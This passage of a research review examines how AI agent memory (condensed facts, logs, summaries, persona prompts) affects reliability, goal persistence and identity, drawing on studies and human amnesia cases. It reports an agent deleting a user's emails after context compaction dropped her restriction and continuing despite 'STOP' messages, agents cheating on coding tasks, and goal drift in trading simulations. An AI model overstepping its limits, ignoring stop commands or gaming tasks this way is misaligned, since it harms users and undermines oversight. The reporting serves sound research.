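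This can go wrong even when nobody lies. Kwon also gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, long conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator. If someone later mentioned in the same conversation that she had lost this status, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none of 16 requests. If she lost it outside the conversation, both kept an unqualified statement that she had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A full log would not have recorded the change either, but it would have shown how old and how casual the remark was.

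The format of a note affects whether its uncertainty survives condensing. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then condensed eight notes into 25 words, or even 12, and a reader model saw only the result. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the condensing, the reader recognised the claim as uncertain in 30.3% of cases with the field and 14.4% with the brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer did not help. Even with the labelled field, Haiku lost the doubt, or the whole claim, most of the time under this much compression.

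### When an agent keeps rewriting its memory

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent repeatedly condenses its experience. Their agents stored lessons about doing household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), running science experiments (ScienceWorld), shopping online (WebShop) and using everyday apps (AppWorld). The researchers also built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles in which the model must work out a hidden rule for changing coloured shapes on a grid. They drew the puzzles from six families, such as puzzles about the largest shape or about shapes inside a frame, so that they could see when a lesson mixed up different families.

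The paper's most striking test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through them again one at a time, with the correct solutions, and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it condensed all the solutions at once, it still solved 18. Over ten repetitions, it solved an average of 55.8% of the puzzles with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% when it condensed the solutions at once. The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed, but in the results that figure is roughly the share it still solved.

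Choosing puzzles that the model has just solved inflates its starting score, because some of those successes may have been lucky. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Puzzle selection can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

One run shows how a correct lesson can do harm. After ten rounds, the memory had shrunk to a single entry: treat the largest shape as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out what is inside. A new puzzle required only erasing every shape of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without the memory, but when given the memory it applied the frame procedure and solved none.

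Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do to its lessons over 400 puzzles, and tested it on new puzzles from the same families:

| What the memory held | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Lessons the model could rewrite after each puzzle | 43.2 |
| Lessons it could add but not change | 50.0 |
| Lessons it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0 |
| Lessons it added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
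| The original solutions | 76.6 |

They distinguish three kinds of damage. The first summary loses information, faulty early lessons distort later ones, and repeated rewriting degrades entries. They call rewriting the most damaging step, but the results in the table suggest that the influence of earlier lessons matters at least as much. Forbidding rewriting gained about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. Hiding them brought no such gain when the model processed eight puzzles per update, so the relative harm of the two depends on how often an agent updates its memory.

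Zhang and colleagues argue that the lessons are faulty because models group experiences that don't belong together, leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fit lessons too closely to repeated examples. They ruled out prompt length as the main cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt told the model to treat its memory as a tentative hint.

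The same happened with more capable models. When four of them managed their own memory files, all improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 updates, which was still better than having no memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%.

On the other tasks, the researchers compared three published condensation methods, one of them in two versions, with a store that kept a separate write-up of each past attempt. A model had produced the write-ups, so even this store was not completely raw. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the write-ups, and between 58% and 85% with the condensation methods. Results in AppWorld were mixed. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with a condensed memory, at 74%, compared with 70% for the best set of write-ups.

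These memories held advice on solving problems. Recording a fact about a user, such as an allergy, doesn't require the model to find a rule that covers hundreds of cases, so user facts may degrade less. But errors can build up in the same way if a system revises those facts by rewriting earlier versions of them.

### When facts beat transcripts

Edogun and colleagues found that condensed memory did better than transcript search on LoCoMo, the set of long conversations that Dai and colleagues also used. On 1,539 questions, their store of facts scored 71.4%, compared with 64.6% for a search of the transcript, and the facts took up a third less of the context window. The model also received the original messages behind the five best-matching facts, so the higher score does not reflect the facts alone.

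Most of the fact store's lead came from questions about time, on which it scored 71.7% and the transcript system scored 46.1%. The extractor had converted phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when it stored them. An excerpt from the transcript could contain the phrase but not the date of the conversation. When asked when one speaker had painted a sunrise, the transcript system answered "last year", while the fact store answered 2022.

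An found the opposite on the same conversations, changing only what the system stored. On 699 of the harder questions, word-for-word excerpts scored 43.9% and extracted facts 28.0%. On LongMemEval-S, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. An gave the model the excerpts with their dates, and they led by 19 points on questions about time. The advantage that Edogun and colleagues found for extracted facts on such questions therefore probably came from attaching a date, which software can do just as well for a log. Edogun and colleagues also used a newer model to extract facts, one turn at a time, but An's gap persisted when a Claude model did both the extracting and the answering.

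Extracted facts did outperform excerpts in two of An's comparisons. The first used artificial conversations in which each planted fact was a single clear statement of a type the extractor looked for. On questions that combined two or three of these facts, the system scored 81.0% with extracted facts and about 25% with excerpts. The second used 446 LoCoMo questions that the conversations do not answer. The agent correctly declined 15.0% of them with facts and 6.5% with excerpts, both poor results.

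Edogun and colleagues instead scored those 446 questions by counting the dataset's listed answers as correct, which put the transcript 14.6 points ahead. If An is right that a system should decline to answer these questions, this scoring rewarded the transcript system for answering them. On the remaining questions, the facts led by 9.6 points when the expected answer was one or two words long and trailed by 3.1 when it was nine or more, though the second difference could be chance. Condensed facts are therefore better suited to questions such as when a contract renews than to questions about exactly what a customer complained of.

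### Checking a fact against its conversation

Condensation can turn different conversations into the same sentence. Let $C$ be the condensation procedure, $e_1$ a conversation in which the caretaker announces that the office will close, and $e_2$ the one in which Priya passes on Tom's guess. It can happen that

$$C(e_1) = C(e_2) = \text{"The office is closed on 12 June"}$$

An agent can't work out from this sentence alone which conversation it came from, however well it reasons, so it needs the log. If the log exists but isn't linked to the fact, the agent has to search for the right conversation and may find a different one about the office.

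The remedy, as in MEMIR, is to link each fact to its source. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes TriMem, a system that searches the facts and then follows their links to the original dialogue. The paper reports that facts were easier to search but preserved 14.5% less of the content of the right answers than the dialogue did. In An's experiment, storing facts alongside the excerpts did not detectably change accuracy, which was 42.5% with both and 43.9% with excerpts alone.

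A link to the log helps only if the agent follows it before acting. Even then, the agent can confirm only that Priya reported a rumour, not that the office will close. In Kwon's access test, the three models that could also consult a reliable staff directory stopped granting wrong requests and still approved the legitimate ones. Priya's assistant may have no such directory, but her original words would at least give it a reason to ask whether she had checked the rumour.

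## What keeps a goal in force across sessions

Priya's remark about the office also included her plan to check the rumour, and condensing removed that plan early on. An agent may notice a missing fact when somebody asks about it, but nobody asks about a plan that is no longer in the record, so the agent never acts on it.

A goal can persist across sessions in three ways. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to send out contracts before a lawyer has approved them. Training might give the model a disposition to be careful with legal documents. This disposition would work in every session without the software retrieving anything, but it would not include the lawyer's name. A developer could instead put the rule in the standing instructions. Or a user might mention the rule once in conversation, in which case it is stored in the log and can affect a later session only if the software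 retrieves it when the agent is about to send a contract.

| Where the goal is | What it needs in order to work | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Nothing further | It is too general for a particular assignment |
| Standing instructions | The model has to follow them | Something else in the context window outweighs them |
| Log | Retrieval has to find the entry at the right moment | The entry stays in the store |

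### Valuing the future without remembering the past

Studies of amnesia bear on whether a disposition can last without memories of events. K.C. could not imagine his future either, which *Eliminating episodic memory?* treats as a sign that remembering and imagining are closely linked. One might expect such a person to care only about the present. Psychologists test this by offering choices such as $60 now or $100 in a year. People usually treat a delayed reward as worth less, and a common formula for its present value is

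$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts the future. With the delay in months and $k = 0.05$, the $100 is worth $62.50 now, so the person waits for it. Someone with $k = 0.1$ values it at about $45 and takes the $60.

K.C. still valued future rewards in a 2012 study of this kind. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues report that people with amnesia do not discount future rewards more steeply than normal, which suggests that valuing a future reward doesn't require imagining one's own future in detail. But imagination can still influence the choice. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites a later study in which healthy people became more patient when researchers asked them to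 imagine spending the money, while amnesic patients did not.

Research on risky choices supports the same conclusion. People often prefer a certain prize to a gamble with a higher average payoff, then reverse that preference when both options are uncertain. One theory is that they imagine how much they would regret gambling away a sure prize. Craver, Cova and colleagues, in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, tested this theory on people who cannot imagine their own futures and found that they showed the usual pattern anyway.

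Concern for the future can therefore survive the loss of episodic memory, much as a trained disposition would survive the deletion of an agent's log. But K.C. had thirty years before his accident to form his preferences, so his case can't show that a language model has any. The choice tasks also presented both rewards to him and didn't require him to remember anything during the delay, so they tested whether he preferred a later reward but not whether he would remember to collect it.

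### Remembering to act later

Psychologists call the second ability prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right time or occasion. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) distinguishes time-based intentions, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, from event-based ones, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens.

A memory store built to recall the past handles deferred intentions poorly, because retrieval usually ranks entries by their similarity to the current request. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A later discussion of revisions may retrieve the request too early. The agent should share the slides when a notice of approval arrives, but that notice may not mention the request. After the agent has shared the slides, the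 request still matches any conversation about them, and an ordinary log may not record whether the agent still has to act on it.

Liu and Gabriel's test simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of its tasks is due. There are 81 tasks to carry out and 74 decoys, and some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as the clock or email. The score is

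$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts due tasks the agent did, $FP$ counts actions that were not due, and $FN$ counts due tasks it missed. An agent that does 6 of 10 due tasks and takes 4 actions that were not due scores 60%.

Across eight models and eight set-ups, the best score was 65.1%. The abstract attributes this score to a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results section reports it as the average across models for agents that could turn on periodic reminders to check their sources. Agents that kept a to-do list in the context window averaged 62.8% and had the fewest false alarms among the competitive set-ups. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes helped agents find more hidden cues, but also caused many false alarms and lowered the average to 57.8%.

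Bei and colleagues used the same week to compare memory systems. These are their results for a Claude Haiku model, in percent:

| Memory system | Due tasks done | False-alarm rate | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 56.8 | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.5 | 83.8 | 48.5 |
| RWM | 56.8 | 16.3 | 64.8 |
| Pro-Memory | 64.2 | 7.5 | 73.2 |

With ordinary retrieval and MemoryOS, the agent did more of the tasks that were due, but it also did more tasks that weren't due. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of ordinary retrieval, which raised its $F_1$ from 52.2% to 66.2% and slightly reduced false alarms. The harm a recall store does therefore depends on how well the model judges what it retrieves.

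Pro-Memory, Bei and colleagues' own system, keeps a separate list of pending intentions. Each has a goal, a condition if the user gave one, a note of whether it applies once or repeatedly, and pointers to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model compares it with the relevant intentions and decides whether to act, look for missing information or wait. After the agent carries out a one-time intention, the software removes it from the list.

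### Showing the agent its task or enforcing it

A list of pending tasks works only if the model follows it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept a project's rules fixed and varied how strongly the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps influenced the agent. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again, with a new work-order number but no request to redo it. The agent repeated the step when it had only the conversation. It also repeated the step when a checklist marked it as done, even though it acknowledged this in its reply. It skipped the step only when the software told it that the step was complete and needed no action.

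The table shows how often Qwen3-235B got through a whole ten-step project without a single mistake, in percent:

| What the agent had | Answering directly | Reasoning before each answer |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 38 | 80 |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55 | 80 |
| An instruction about the current step | 84 | 88 |
| The instruction, with software blocking invalid actions | 98 | 95 |

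Reasoning greatly narrowed the differences. Without it, the agent scored between 0% and 2% when a retrieval store replaced the conversation as the record of the project, mostly because it left out steps. The agent also did better with a checklist it wrote itself (70%) than with the accurate one the software supplied, although nothing verified its own entries.

Blocking helps only when the software can decide correctly what is allowed. When another model reworded the users' requests, the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step, and success with blocking fell from 100% to 78% on the episodes compared. On PM-Bench, where the difficulty is recognising a cue, Qwen3-235B did best when the software just showed it the record. Each project also took place in a single 44-turn conversation. A program can easily carry its list of steps into a new session, but the experiment did not test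 whether the agent would follow the list equally well there.

### When a restriction disappears

In the best-known case of a lost instruction, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her restriction. The agent began clearing old mail and continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW". Simon Willison reproduces her account on his blog.

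AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes this as an attempt to delete Yue's emails. The explanation is her own, and she was not sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that instructions to be proactive had caused the problem. Yue replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed something.

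In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted email without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, always after the software had condensed the conversation. The summary omitted the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. This supports Yue's explanation, though it can't prove what happened in her inbox.

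Repeating the restriction in the user's next message reduced the violations from 30 to 13. Some violations may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam.

Summaries of an agent's session seem to lose restrictions more often than goals. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing what it must not touch. The model can also often work out what it was building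 from the files, whereas a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

They also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. These omissions did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary. An agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to include that rule in a summary.

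Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. The summaries of real coding sessions kept 81% of users' instructions, while those in Wang and colleagues' main tests kept an average of 17%. For the main tests, Wang and colleagues planted restrictions in long histories about other matters, but even when they used restrictions that people had written in real software projects, the summaries kept at most 28.6%. The models that wrote the summaries may explain much of the remaining difference, since Wang and colleagues mostly used small open-weight ones.

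In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the software kept the system prompt when it condensed the rest, so a rule placed there would have survived. Wang and colleagues used a separate list to protect rules that users mention in passing. A small model read each user message and copied any restriction into the list, which the software added to every summary. This preserved over 90% of the planted restrictions, and the agent complied with them at least 93% of the time.

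### Drifting from a goal that is still in view

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses "commitment drift" to mean that an intention is missing from later contexts, and "binding drift" to mean that the goal and the thing it concerns are both present but the model loses the connection between them. Experiments on goal drift have also found agents acting against a goal that they can read and sometimes state correctly.

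Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Emails and news articles then pressed the agents towards the competing goal without ordering them to change. To measure drift in what the agents bought, the researchers used

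$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that an agent invested in line with its goal when left alone, and $\phi_e$ is the share it invested that way in the test. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the score is 0 if the share does not fall.

The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them that the goal they were given was their only one greatly reduced the drift. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, so dispositions from training may have competed with the goal in the prompt.

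The agents had more trouble in another test, where they pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Across the models, failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong stocks.

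Arike and colleagues ran two further tests to find the cause of drift. In the first, meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift, which suggests that the distance between the goal and the current step was not the main cause. In the second, they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own earlier turns, and do so more as examples accumulate. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, which counts as maximum drift, so the test showed only indirectly whether agents copy sensible but outdated behaviour. Most of the correlations with drift in the original task were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

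Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025. They measured drift at each step from the agent's current holdings:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that work against it. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Unlike the earlier score, it returns to 0 if the agent corrects its course.

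Under the same kind of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, while drift in all the newer models stayed near 0. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently held to the goal.

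The models inherited GPT-4o mini's investments along with its record, so part of the drift came from failing to undo earlier actions. In a version where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps, most models put new money in the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a score of 0 within ten steps.

A different test used each model's own record and, after 15 steps, changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal. Drift also did not correspond to how well a model ranks its instructions. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT ones, yet it was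 among the most likely to inherit drift. This counts somewhat against the view that the authority of a message's position largely determines what an agent does.

The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to place insured patients ahead of others regardless of how ill they were. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading with many tools.

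These results matter for logs because a log records what the agent did as well as what people told it. If an agent once sent a contract without approval, retrieval may fetch that entry when a similar contract comes up. The entry then serves as an example of sending contracts without approval, even if the standing instructions still forbid it. A record of success could help in the same way. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, though the difference was usually not significant.

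However, the models in these tests received a long, unbroken record of earlier turns, while an agent usually gets a few excerpts labeled as memories. A better test would give one model the same past misconduct as earlier turns, as retrieved excerpts and as an extracted fact, then compare how often the model repeats it.

### Stored preferences that spread to other tasks

A memory that records no goal can still change what an agent pursues. For *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent had to choose settings for a professional tool while its memory held stories about the user's private life. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who skims novels. The agent would be drifting if it chose "quick" validation where the task needs "comprehensive".

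For each scenario, the researchers counted the important settings that the model chose worse values for with memories than without them. Across eight models, this happened to between 38% and 83% of the important settings when the memories revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift, and to between 5% and 12% when they were neutral memories about the user's life. These are worst cases, because the researchers had a model rewrite each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible. Some stories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers gave each scenario stories written for a different one, without shared words, the gap between trait-revealing and neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 in GPT-5.4.

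The drift also appeared when three memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. They often dropped a story's private setting and kept the preference as a general rule, so the agent could no longer tell that the preference concerned novels. But condensing can't be the whole cause, because the drift also occurred in the main tests, which gave the agent the full stories.

Records of particular experiences in an agent's log can act as a temporary disposition, so the weights do not supply all of its dispositions. For example, stories about somebody's reading habits can make an agent careless with a catalogue. In Llama 3.3 70B, the stories shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for example, impatient. Pushing the activations the other way restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

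Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate model that screened memories for relevance removed all the harmful ones in these scenarios, where private life and work were unrelated. In 50 cases where relevance was less obvious, the screening model kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. In one of those cases, the user followed Peter Singer's ethics, which is relevant to meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

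## What keeps an agent's identity stable

Whether an agent has stayed the same depends on what people expect of it. Stories about a user's private reading can make an agent careless at work, but the user would hardly call it a different agent. Suppose a clinic runs an assistant named Ada. Patients may expect Ada to remain cautious and patient from week to week, which requires stable traits. They may expect it to answer "Ada" whenever they ask who they are talking to. They may also expect it to know its history with them from the first appointment, which requires a continuous life story. If the clinic deleted Ada's log, Ada would lose that life story but could still use the same name.

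Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, measured several kinds of stability separately in agents running GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. The agents scored 0 in all five experiments for reliably stating their assigned name and role. Yet in three of the five they got the maximum score of 1 for persistence, meaning that their descriptions of themselves and their goals stayed similar from one session to the next. The naming test was strict, and Perrier and Bennett suggest that a looser one might have given a higher score. The persistence score has a different weakness:

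$$P = 1 - \frac{\bar{c}}{m}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average change in the agent's description of itself from one session to the next, and $m$ is the largest difference between any two of its descriptions, plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because the formula compares the agent only with itself, an agent whose descriptions vary by a few words can score the same as one whose descriptions vary widely. With only two sessions, almost any change gives a score near 0. The results show that an agent can fail at naming itself and still describe itself consistently, but they are a poor basis for ranking agents.

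### Knowing one's character without remembering one's life

People with amnesia can lose most of their life story and still know what they are like. *Is there something special about the self?* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reviews the case of W.J., who suffered a blow to the head shortly after her first term at college. When researchers asked her to recall a specific event for each of a set of cue words, such as "car" and "brave", she could recall nothing from recent years. She could still rate her personality during that term. Her memory returned within about a month, and her new ratings agreed with the earlier ones.

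W.J. may have relied on older memories, since she could still recall some events from more than a year before the injury, according to *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*. That explanation fails for D.B., a man of 79 who could not recollect a single thing he had ever done after his heart stopped and his brain went short of oxygen. He rated his own traits on two occasions, and his daughter rated him too. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

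| Ratings compared | D.B. | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| His own, on two occasions | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| His own and his daughter's ratings of him | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| His ratings of his daughter and her own | 0.23 | 0.61 |

D.B. knew his own character about as well as anyone does, but he no longer knew his daughter's, and he thought the British had discovered America in 1812. Klein and colleagues suggest that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other general knowledge. *Sameness and the self* also separates trait knowledge from other facts about oneself, such as one's birth year, which D.B. had forgotten.

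D.B. and W.J. could have learned about their own personalities before their injuries. A harder test is whether someone with amnesia notices a change in personality after the injury. K.C. had been thrill-seeking and extroverted before his motorcycle accident, and *Memory as Social Glue* describes him afterwards as friendly but rather reserved. According to Klein and colleagues, Tulving found in 1993 that K.C. could describe his new personality with considerable accuracy, although he remembered no occasion when he had shown it.

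Unlike K.C., a woman with Alzheimer's disease known as K.R. did not revise her view of herself as dementia changed her. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference to semantic memory, because K.R. had largely lost the ability to add to her general knowledge and K.C. had not. It acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive. The case of R.J., a young man with autism, supports the same explanation. He had probably never been able to recall events normally, yet his ratings of himself agreed with his mother's ratings of him about as well as other sons' ratings agreed with their mothers'.

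Losing memories of the past can, however, weaken self-knowledge in at least some patients. In *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) tested S.G., who had lost memories from before his brain injury. He was less certain of his traits than other people were. Healthy people also recognise words better after judging whether those words describe them, but S.G. showed no such advantage.

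*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia* raises the alternative possibility that patients describe themselves by introspecting when asked, rather than by looking up a stored description. If so, K.C. did not have to update a stored description after his character changed, because he judged his character as it was when he was asked. An agent could likewise describe its character by reading a profile in its context window or by producing an answer from dispositions in its weights. The two answers may differ if someone has edited the profile.

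The philosopher Carl Craver, who took part in the research on amnesia and future rewards, argues that people with amnesia have selves. This goes against a tradition, usually traced to John Locke, which holds that remembering earlier experiences makes someone the same person over time. K.C. could not remember his earlier experiences, but he knew his own character and still cared about rewards he would receive later.

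On Craver's view, such patients can still have lost something. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* reports on people in Toulouse with severe amnesia who kept feeling that they had just woken up. One of them said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". They had lost the sense of a continuous life, which knowing one's traits does not supply.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

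In February 2026, an always-on assistant named Paul, running Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting from its user on the chat service Discord as if Paul were someone else. It also denied that it could send messages on Discord. After the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", the agent went back to talking as Paul.

Before the greeting, the agent's software had been sending it "heartbeats", scheduled messages prompting it to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro first suspected that repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. But when the persona prompt was present on every turn, the agent never failed in 46 attempts, one of which replayed the original conversation word for word.

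The cause was a software fault that added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history remained intact. The agent could still read what it had said as Paul, but its system prompt no longer contained the instruction to be Paul.

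Fraile Navarro used this fault as an experiment. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as another party, failed to recognise that it was on Discord, or sent the user the code meant only for answering heartbeats.

| Persona prompt when the user wrote | What came just before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Missing | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
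| Missing | A conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored for the user's message | Heartbeats | 0 of 10 failed |

All ten sessions with a single heartbeat and no persona prompt failed, and adding more heartbeats did not make failure more likely. In all five sessions of a further test, the agent referred to Paul as someone else while the prompt was missing, then as itself on the next turn, once the prompt was back.

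The original incident had seemed to end when the user objected. In the experiment, the same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Even then, the recovery was mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt throughout.

Those figures come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro adopted after seeing the replies. No agent in either group said simply that it was Paul. Agents with the prompt gave answers such as "Paul" with "Opus 4.5 under the hood", and the coders disagreed about whether to count them. The later scheme classifies replies by which identity takes the role of "I". Under the scheme fixed in advance, the result was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the conclusion does not depend on the change.

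A user could easily miss the switch. When the greeting left out the name Paul, none of the ten agents without the prompt treated Paul as someone else, and their conversation looked normal, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. An assistant can therefore be polite, helpful and familiar with the conversation while speaking as a different character from the one its developer set up.

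The conversation with a person shows that a log alone can sometimes maintain a persona. Unlike the heartbeats, it involved a human and contained much more text about Paul, and it is unclear which difference mattered. It is also unclear how much of the switch to Claude came from the trained default character and how much from the remaining system prompt, which belonged to the underlying software, Claude Code. All the sessions used one model and one set-up.

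### Swapping memories between agents

Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a world of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote for itself. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one such world.

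At intervals they saved copies of the agents. They then gave copies of twenty ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memories, leaving their personas alone. They also made the opposite combination, with the authoritarian persona and each ordinary agent's memories. Every copy completed 40 tasks that yielded 105 measures of personality. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the most extreme result from the unmodified authoritarian agent:

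| Persona | Memories | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues conclude that either swap moves an agent about 60% of the way towards its donor. A stricter calculation starts from where ordinary agents actually are and ends at the donor's average position:

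$$\text{share of the way} = \frac{x_{\text{swapped}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}}{x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

This gives 59% for the memories and 53% for the persona, a small but statistically significant difference. The scale measures distance from ordinary agents in any direction, so on its own it doesn't prove that the swapped agents resembled the donor, though a plot of the results places them between the ordinary agents and the donor. All twenty pairs also shared the same donor, and one with a less forceful persona might have written memories with much less effect.

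The researchers then restarted the world with some agents carrying another agent's memories and conversation history. In one pair, an ordinary agent received the history of the authoritarian agent, which had by then fallen silent. The recipient took no actions for 24 hours, whereas an unmodified copy of it took 49 actions. That may show a change of character, but a history full of silence could also simply lead an agent to stay silent.

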